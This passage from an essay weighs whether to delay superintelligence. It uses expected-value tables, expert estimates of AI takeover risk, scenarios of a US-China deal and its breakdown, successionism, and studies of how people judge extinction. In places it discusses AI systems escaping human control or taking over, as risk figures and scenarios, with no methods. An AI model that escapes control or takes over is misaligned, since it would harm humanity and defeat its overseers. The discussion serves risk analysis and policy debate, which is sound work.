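| Same rivals, failure leaves 84% of the value | 0.0000015% | 0.18% | Wait |
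| Same rivals, failure leaves 99% | 0.0000015% | 0.011% | Wait |
| 0.1% risk of another disaster, failure leaves nothing | 0.1% | 1.1% | Wait |
| Same risk, aliens recover 84% after any disaster | 0.016% | 0.18% | Wait |
| Same risk, AI successor worth 99% of success | About 0.1% | 0.011% | Launch |
| AI successor exactly as good as success | Any | None | Launch |
| Same 0.1% risk, AI failure as bad as success is good | About 0.1% | 2.2% | Wait |
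| Waiting raises the risk of AI failure to 11% | Any | None | Launch |
| 2% chance that the pause never ends | 1.8% | 1.1% | Launch |
| Only people now alive count, risk falls to 9% | 0.75% | 1.1% | Wait |
| Only people now alive count, risk falls to 9.5% | 0.75% | 0.55% | Launch |
| Only people now alive count, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 1.1% | Launch |

The changes from "wait" to "launch" come from whose interests count, how much safer AI becomes during the wait, and what a failed transition would leave behind. No row changes from "wait" to "launch" because of galaxies lost to expansion or to rivals.

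### When it matters whose interests count

People who hold impersonal and person-affecting views often agree about whether to wait. With a 0.1 percent yearly risk of other disasters, someone who counts all future people should wait a year if doing so lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.09 percentage points. For someone who counts only people now alive, the threshold is 0.68 points. They disagree only when the reduction falls between these figures.

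Even within that range, a modest concern for future generations can justify waiting. If the risk falls by half a percentage point and delay loses almost nothing for future generations, a person should wait provided she gives them at least a little over a third of the weight she gives to everyone now living.

### How much a slowdown would lower the risk

Nobody can measure how quickly the risk from AI would fall during a slowdown, so the evidence is mainly expert judgment. Many experts have estimated the size of the danger. *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic puts the risk of extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*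 (2026). *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nikola Jurkovic of the AI testing organization METR gives similar odds that AI will destroy or disempower humanity by the end of 2030 without a substantial slowdown.

None of these figures shows how much of the danger a delay would remove. For that, we need estimates with and without one.

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) compares plans that require different amounts of political support. He estimates a 75 percent risk of an AI takeover if almost nobody makes a serious effort to prevent one. With strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, he estimates 7 percent.

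The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes a similar comparison. *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by his team at the AI Futures Project, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says people are more likely than not to lose control of AI under present conditions. With the deal, he still expects about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe.

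If "more likely than not" means 50 percent, Kokotajlo's figures imply that a decade's delay would reduce the risk by 35 percentage points. About 7.5 percent of people now alive would die during that decade, so even someone who counted only people now alive should accept the delay if it reduced the risk by more than about 4.1 points. The 35-point reduction would be enough even at Bostrom's higher death rate.

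Someone who starts with a risk of 10 percent can't expect a 35-point improvement, but can apply the same proportional change. Kokotajlo's estimates imply that the risk falls by about 11 percent of its current level each year, and Greenblatt's imply about 21 percent. The first year would therefore remove 1.1 or 2.1 percentage points. Both exceed the 0.68 points needed to justify waiting for the sake of people now alive.

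These estimates are not independent, because *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026) counts Greenblatt among the people behind Kokotajlo's scenario. They also compare whole programs of safety work, not just different amounts of time. Kokotajlo's deal requires companies to publish their research methods and governments to inspect data centers, and Greenblatt's lowest figure assumes extensive investment in safety. A pause without any of these measures would probably achieve much less, particularly if researchers need experience with new systems to learn how to make them safe.

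The third weakness is that an average over ten years doesn't show when the improvement would come. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would not be enough to solve alignment, and that even a decade might not be enough if only humans did the research. He hopes that human-level AI researchers, once people could trust them, would finish the work within a few years, so most of the benefit might come late. Suppose the risk stayed at 50 percent for five years and then fell to 15 percent over the next five. Someone who considered one year at a time would see no benefit in waiting the first year and would launch at once, although waiting the full decade would be far better.

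### What happens if the deal breaks down

Kokotajlo's team estimates about a 50 percent chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously weaken before 2040, and about a 10 percent chance that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected by then. By the time a deal failed, the world might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when the deal began, so a renewed race could move much faster.

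The researcher Tom Davidson calls this accumulated computing power "dry tinder". In a passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), he considers a world where limited computing power would have prevented an explosion in AI abilities and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent. In that world, a failed deal could cause the explosion.

This objection is weaker when the starting risk is higher. Suppose a deal has a 50 percent chance of holding. If holding would lower the risk from 10 to 5 percent and a breakdown would raise it to 20 percent, the average risk would be 12.5 percent, which is worse than no deal. Someone who starts at 50 percent has much more to gain. Kokotajlo's 15 percent may already allow for breakdowns, but even if it applies only when the deal holds, a ten-year attempt would still benefit people now alive unless a breakdown raised the risk above about 77 percent.

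*Plan A by AI 2040* replies that a faster race may not be much more dangerous, because people would enter it knowing more about alignment. This is plausible if research goes well during the deal, but faster progress would also leave less time to apply that knowledge. Kokotajlo himself answers that both countries should be able to destroy any data centers built after the deal began, which would return them to roughly their original position. That would remove most of the extra computing power if governments were willing to destroy extremely valuable equipment in a crisis.

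The plan would let AI reach the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s and then use enormous numbers of these systems for research during the slowdown. Another objection, from a commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, is that people would lose control of a million such geniuses regardless of the regulations. If so, the pause would have to begin at a lower level of ability, where AI systems would contribute less to safety research.

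### How long a useful wait could last

Even supporters of a slowdown expect its advantages to run out. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the risk from AI should fall during a delay while other risks grow, until further delay stops helping. He expects this to take decades, not centuries. He also notes that international agreements often fail and that cheaper computing would eventually make secret projects too hard to detect. The scenario's forecasters estimate that a country hiding 1.5 percent of its AI chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

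The numbers above support Alexander's estimate. If the risk from AI fell by 11 percent each year, and other disasters had a constant 0.1 percent yearly chance of ending civilization, the best time to launch would be in about 21 years for a starting AI risk of 10 percent and in about 34 years for a starting risk of 50 percent. Rising risks from other disasters would shorten both waits.

### What a failed transition leaves behind

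The existence of aliens or the possibility of conscious machines isn't enough to make the fallback value high. Aliens can recover 84 percent of the value only if the failed AI leaves space open to them. If the AI leaves them no space and creates nothing worthwhile itself, the limit for a one-year wait rises from 0.18 percent back to 1.1 percent.

Successionism changes the decision only for someone confident that the particular AI that escapes control, which people did not intend to build, would be valuable. Someone who gives that AI a 30 percent chance of being as valuable as a good human future, and no value otherwise, should accept a loss of up to 0.77 percent from a one-year wait. That is several times the yearly risk of another disaster on any of the earlier estimates, so she should still wait.

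For people now alive, the fallback value depends on whether they survive and how they live afterwards. Anyone killed by a machine civilization gains nothing from it, however wonderful it is. But if half of them survived a failed transition and lived as well and as long as they would after a successful one, the largest loss worth accepting would fall from 1.1 to 0.55 percent. Deaths during the year would exceed that limit, so launching would be better.

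### Choosing a pace and choosing which risks to reduce

Alien replacement matters more when people decide which risks to work on than when they decide whether to wait. People arguing for waiting usually compare a percentage point of safety with a loss of billionths of the territory, so even a large change in the fallback value doesn't affect the answer. Someone dividing a budget between pandemics and AI may be comparing projects of similar value, so a much smaller change could reverse the ranking.

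Suppose a foundation can either lower the risk of human extinction from a pandemic by 0.03 percentage points or lower the risk of a misaligned, expanding AI by 0.01 points. If nobody else would use the space, the pandemic project is three times as valuable on an impersonal view. If aliens would recover 84 percent of the value after a pandemic but nothing after an AI takeover, the pandemic project keeps only 16 percent of its value, and the AI project is about twice as valuable.

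The reversal depends on Riché's uncertain estimates of how much territory aliens would take and how well they would use it. If aliens recovered only half the value, the pandemic project would still be better. It would also remain three times as valuable for someone who counts only people now alive, because both disasters would kill everyone and aliens settling distant galaxies would not help the victims.

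## Do people reason from the cosmos or towards what they already want

Claims about galaxies, aliens and the future of intelligence seldom determine whether waiting for safer AI is worthwhile, yet people on both sides keep making them. Perhaps they find the arguments convincing and haven't worked through the numbers. Or perhaps they already wanted AI to arrive quickly or slowly, and adopted a view of the universe that supports that preference.

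Motives can't make an argument wrong, but they affect how much a person's opinion is worth as evidence. Suppose a reader gives a 50 percent chance that building AI quickly is wise. She then hears an endorsement of speed from a careful expert, who would give it 80 percent of the time if speed were wise and 20 percent if it weren't. Her estimate should rise to 80 percent. If the endorsement came instead from an executive whose company profits from speed, and who would give it 90 percent of the time if speed were wise and 80 percent if it weren't, her estimate should rise only to about 53 percent. The executive may still have excellent arguments, but the reader would have to check them herself.

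### Four signs of rationalization

Four kinds of evidence would suggest that someone is reasoning towards a conclusion she already wanted:

- She favored the policy before she knew the cosmic argument for it.
- She accepts the implications of her cosmic view that she likes and ignores the others.
- She keeps the same policy when she changes her mind about the cosmos.
- Her beliefs match what benefits her, such as her income, status or peace of mind.

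All four can have innocent explanations. People sometimes find good arguments for things they already believed. A policy may also survive a change in cosmology for a good reason. For example, alien rivals would take so little territory during a short delay that a cautious person can keep her view whether or not she expects them. Her consistency would be suspicious only if her new belief should have reversed the decision, such as the belief that any AI that escaped control would be as good a successor as humanity could hope for.

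Both sides also have incentives. AI developers benefit if people think AI is safe enough to build, and safety researchers benefit if people think it is dangerous enough to study.

### Same universe, opposite policies

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan compares Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, with the investor Marc Andreessen. Brennan points out that both expect AI to shape the whole future and think humanity's descendants can and should spread across the stars. Yet Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that people who push for delay are responsible for the deaths of those AI could have saved. They differ mainly because Yudkowsky thinks nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence that wouldn't kill everyone.

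Andreessen and Yudkowsky could each drop the cosmic claims from their arguments and still support the same policies. Andreessen also appeals to hungry people and sick children whom AI could help, and Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone now alive. This suggests that their cosmic beliefs don't decide the question for them, though it doesn't show that they are rationalizing, since people often have several honest reasons for one conclusion.

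Supporters of haste often overlook implications of their views that count against it. Ćirković urged humanity to settle space early, although his own figures imply that a century's delay would waste a negligible share of the available energy. Effective accelerationists want civilization to use ever more energy, but steady growth would reach a limit fairly soon by cosmic standards. In *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (Hendrix 2025), Becker, a science journalist with a PhD in cosmology, explains that if energy use grew by 3 percent a year, humanity would need all the energy on Earth within a couple of hundred years. It would need the Sun's entire output about 1,000 years later, and all the energy in the observable universe a few thousand years after that. Starting ten years late would postpone the limit by only ten years.

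Cautious people also stop following their arguments at convenient points. Most people who worry about the far future get off what Cotra calls the "train to crazy town" before their reasoning reaches infinite worlds and computer simulations. According to Brennan, they find it hard to give a principled reason for stopping where they do, and they want to change the subject when someone asks.

Brennan still thinks it makes sense to stop following an argument at some point. Human reasoning is unreliable, so a person who concludes that a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction justifies genocide has probably made a mistake. Stopping whenever a conclusion seems unacceptable is a good defense against terrible conclusions, but a person can also use this rule to protect whatever she believed at the start. Her reasoning would be easier to trust if she said in advance what kinds of conclusion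 she would reject.

### Successionism as relief

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) explains why the idea of AI replacing humanity might spread even if it were false. It starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Most people who build AI know the basic argument that it could end human control of the future, but they also want to see themselves as good.

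Kulveit describes four other sources of discomfort. It is sad to think that machines may make human abilities and achievements irrelevant, and extinction is dreadful to think about. People also want to be on the winning side of history. And they have learned from the last few centuries that technology usually makes life better, which conflicts with warnings about AI.

AI developers would lose all this discomfort if they believed a story in which they were heroes, history was on their side and the future would be good. Successionism is such a story because it treats human extinction as a success. Kulveit thinks cultures usually build these stories from existing ideas, such as Moravec's description of machines as humanity's children, the campaign against speciesism, and the belief that progress is inevitable.

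Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people close to AI development, and to grow as very powerful AI approaches. Researchers could test this by surveying engineers' views before and after they join AI companies, and comparing them with engineers who take other jobs. Kulveit illustrates his account with quotations from successionists, which show that the comforting ideas exist but not why people adopted them. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when few people felt pressure from approaching superintelligence, so relief from that pressure probably doesn't explain where successionist ideas came from. It could still explain why more people find them attractive now.

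The main reply is that explaining why people hold a belief does not refute it. Kulveit says he is setting aside whether successionism is true, but he also calls it false and dangerous. Some readers objected that many successionists reached their view by thinking seriously about consciousness and value. One reader doubted that successionists had felt any fear or sadness that the view could relieve. Another thought powerful AI might be the best way to keep some form of intelligence alive, and mentioned not working in the industry and so not having a developer's reasons to want reassurance.

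Readers also pointed out that the same explanation can apply to the fear of AI. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that this fear appeals to people partly because it makes them feel they have secret, important knowledge. Even a very high estimate of the risk can be comforting, because someone who is nearly certain of disaster has little worse news to fear and needn't worry that her own mistakes will change the outcome.

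Kulveit answered that ethics and long-range forecasting are so difficult that people can find impressive arguments for almost any position. He thinks they tend to choose a position that suits beliefs they hold for other reasons. This is a good reason to distrust confidence about the far future, but it also applies to his own rejection of successionism.

Some of the comforting beliefs he lists are common among people who worry about AI. Safety researchers at AI companies may tell themselves that responsible people should build AI before others do, or that they need to be close to the technology to make it safe. These claims may well be true, but believing them also lets researchers keep well-paid jobs at companies building something they consider dangerous.

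### Cosmic ideals and business interests

Other critics think that cosmic ideals serve the interests of the technology industry. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the label "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In a 2024 paper, they argue that the goal of building AI with general human-level abilities has its roots in Anglo-American eugenics. They think the movement to build it still contains much of that tradition's racism, ableism and other prejudice.

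They also argue that AI developers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability while their systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power. They recommend that developers instead build systems for well-defined tasks, for which researchers can develop safety procedures.

The history of an idea is weak evidence about why people hold it today, since many supporters may not know that history or may reject it. The charge about accountability is easier to test. Evidence would support it if companies appealed to humanity's long-term future mainly when asked to answer for a present harm.

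Some leaders may also have a personal reason to want superintelligence soon. Torres points out that OpenAI's Sam Altman signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain digitized if he dies too soon. But anyone who hopes to live as a digital mind also has a reason to want AI to be safe.

Becker is more direct about self-interest. He told Hendrix that technology billionaires have found a worldview in which their own interests and humanity's coincide. He thinks it gives them "moral absolution" and the promise of escape from every limit, including death. The belief does match the financial interests of executives whose companies grow faster if AI does. But the match can't show whether the belief or the financial interest came first, because someone who sincerely believed that AI would save the world would have good reason to start an AI company.

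Becker's 2025 book *More Everything Forever* offers a similar explanation of effective altruists. In an EA Forum review of the chapter about them, Manuel Del Río Rodríguez says it concludes that fear of death ultimately drives them. This explanation fits the case for patience badly, because someone mainly afraid of dying would want superintelligence to cure aging as soon as possible. Bostrom's 2003 argument implies that a delay of millions of years could be worthwhile, even though everyone now alive would die long before it ended.

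Del Río Rodríguez, who says he is probably not an effective altruist, calls it unfair to leave out how much some of these philosophers give away. He reports that MacAskill donates up to 50 percent of his income and Ord up to 30 percent. These gifts are good evidence that both men act on ethical arguments even when it costs them money. They are weaker evidence that the men act on cosmic arguments, because ordinary concern for people in poverty can also justify giving away a large share of one's income.

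Brennan thinks Torres treats people who share a few assumptions as though they accepted an entire ideology. Much of what Torres objects to, such as raising money and advising governments, is what all social movements do. Large funders in effective altruism also divide their money between present and future people, rather than spending it all on the far future.

According to Brennan, the real disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might cause extinction within 30 years will worry most about AI, while others will worry more about climate change. That seems right but incomplete, because motives can also affect which facts people believe. Someone who wants to keep building AI may find a low estimate of the danger more convincing, while someone who has spent ten years warning about AI may prefer a high one.

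### How people judge extinction

Psychologists have tested whether arguments about the future change how people judge human extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the second and third meant that they considered extinction uniquely bad.

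Different groups answered different versions of the question. One replaced humans with zebras, another replaced death with sterilization, a third included a reminder to think about long-term consequences, and a fourth described a wonderful future that only extinction would prevent. The table gives the share who considered extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
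|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras instead of humans | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilization instead of death | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder about the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The studies had 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans, 196 students and 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk. Because the researchers assigned versions at random, the differences within each column probably reflect the wording, although the US result for sterilization could be due to chance. Many people evidently don't think about the long-term future until someone mentions it, and then they change their answer. This is some evidence that they respond to reasons, though some may instead have taken the reminder as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted.

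The data on the 71 people in the last column don't show whether the argument or the commitment came first. Schubert and colleagues suggest that seeing extinction as uniquely bad may lead people to work on preventing it. But people who join that work for other reasons, such as friends or an interesting job, will hear the argument often and may come to accept it. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to question people before they joined and follow them for several years.

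An earlier study in the same paper, with 183 Americans, has a similar problem. The better participants expected the future to be, the worse they considered extinction (a correlation of 0.51). They may have reasoned from a good future to the badness of losing it, or those already attached to humanity may have imagined a better future for it.

Polls within the effective altruism movement also can't show whether people's reasoning about the cosmos came before what they wanted. In March 2025, for example, the EA Forum held a poll on whether to prioritize preventing extinction or improving the futures in which humanity survives. Its voters had already chosen to spend time on a site where people discuss such questions.

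### When arguments don't change priorities

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that people can accept a step in an argument without changing their priorities. They asked 185 Americans how likely extinction was within 100 years, and how likely it would have to be to deserve society's very highest priority. The median answers were 5 and 30 percent. Among 143 people in China, the medians were 15 and 40 percent.

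In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, researchers tried to lower the second figure. Half the participants first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people. This made the much larger stakes of extinction more obvious, and the median probability they required fell from 20 to 9.5 percent. The participants then divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five other causes, such as healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favor preventing extinction, the average was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

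In another experiment, some of the 568 American participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Most learned the method, with 85 percent solving at least two of three practice problems. Their priorities were almost identical to those of people without the training (−0.69 and −0.68).

Surprisingly, the training did lower estimates of the probability of extinction this century. The median was 12 percent without training and 5 percent with it. This could be rationalization. Participants had just learned that even a small chance of an enormous disaster can deserve high priority, and a lower estimate made it easier to keep their priorities unchanged. A simpler explanation is that practice with probabilities made them more careful, and the results are consistent with both.

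Stable priorities may also reflect a value. A person who cares mainly about suffering today has little reason to change her priorities after being shown the arithmetic. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine this preference closely. Their questions were also about extinction in general, so we can't infer from the results how anyone would respond to an argument about distant galaxies or how AI developers form their views.

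The way a question is asked also affects the answer. About 63 percent of the 185 Americans, asked about extinction risk alone, agreed that reducing it should be society's very highest priority. A separate group of 251 ranked it sixth of eight issues, behind law and order and ahead of transportation.

### When informed people debate AI risk

Most participants in these surveys had probably spent little time on the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 better-informed people discussed it at length. One group consisted of experts worried about AI, and the other mainly of skeptical forecasters with good records on other questions. The project took place in April and May 2023, after a 2022 tournament revealed large disagreements between experts and forecasters.

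The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds, but they expected the answer to one of the best to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

The two groups disagreed much less over a longer period. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that the median skeptic gave a 30 percent chance that AI would severely harm humanity within 1,000 years, compared with 40 percent for the worried group. These estimates covered a wider range of outcomes than those for 2100, including large falls in population or well-being.

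These answers don't fit the idea that the skeptics simply wanted to believe AI was harmless. But a disaster several centuries away requires little action today, so it is easy for them to admit that it might happen. Both groups may also have reasoned honestly from different assumptions about how fast technology changes. The organizers chose people because they disagreed, so the results aren't evidence of how stubborn experts usually are. The project was about the size of the risk, so it leaves open whether either group would have changed its policy in response to a new cosmic claim.

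### People who changed sides

A change of mind is better evidence of honest reasoning if the person loses something by it. Torres was a longtermist philosopher before deciding that longtermism was deeply harmful, and has since received death threats and harassment as a critic. Yudkowsky started an institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, and later became one of the best-known advocates of stopping it. Both gave up positions they had publicly defended. But Yudkowsky changed his mind about whether a superintelligence would be safe, not about the size of the universe. People who change sides can also gain new supporters to make up for those they lose.

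Bostrom's work has moved in the opposite direction. In 2003 he put safety far ahead of speed for the sake of future lives. He made a similar case in 2013, using what he considered a conservative estimate of at least 10¹⁶ such lives. By 2024 he was also worried that delays could prevent superintelligence forever. In his 2026 model, which counts only people now alive, launching superintelligence while the risk is still high is often better than waiting.

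The cosmology barely changed over those 23 years. The 2003 and 2026 papers reach different conclusions mainly because they count different people. The 2003 paper had already noted that anyone who counts only existing people should care about speed as well as safety, because more of them would live to enjoy the benefits if those came sooner. The 2026 model develops that point in detail. Its presence in the 2003 paper is some evidence against the suspicion that Bostrom's conclusion changed because he is now 23 years older, although his model does give older people more reason to hurry.

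His critics have better grounds to complain about which analysis he chose to finish. He postponed the one that includes future generations, so his most detailed calculation so far is the one that most favors haste. Readers who take it as his overall judgment will think the case for speed is stronger than he has argued, though the postponement doesn't reveal his motives.

### Cosmic reasons in real decisions

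People could sincerely hold cosmic views that still have little effect on what companies and governments do. The best evidence of an effect would be a company document, legal filing or policy text that gave a cosmic reason for a particular decision, such as when to release a system or how much to spend on safety.

The best-known cosmic statements by people in the industry don't explain specific decisions about AI systems. Page defended digital life in an argument at a party, Sutton described the succession to AI in an interview, and Musk wrote on social media about spreading superintelligence to the stars. Torres also quotes an essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggests that digital human minds might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", but it doesn't explain such a decision either. Four statements are far too few to show that no company has ever made such a decision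 for cosmic reasons.

Musk has said that Page's argument was one of his reasons for helping to found OpenAI. If so, a cosmic view influenced a major decision by alarming someone who rejected it.

When leaders explain why they want AI soon, they often give reasons that don't depend on anything outside the solar system. Becker told Hendrix that Altman has recommended building superintelligence and asking it how to solve climate change. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has argued that the world will miss its climate goals anyway and should use more energy to reach advanced AI quickly. Becker objects that climate change is mainly a political problem, which a more intelligent machine wouldn't solve.

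Public appeals for caution can also leave out the cosmos. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Yudkowsky signed it, and so did Altman. The statement doesn't mention future generations or other galaxies. Some signatories may still have cared most about these, since a short text meant to attract wide support would naturally omit the most disputed reasons for it.

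Private documents would therefore be more informative than public ones, especially those written before a decision. A memo that recommended a costly delay because of the number of reachable galaxies would be strong evidence that someone had followed a cosmic argument against the company's interest. The same argument for a profitable launch would be much harder to interpret.
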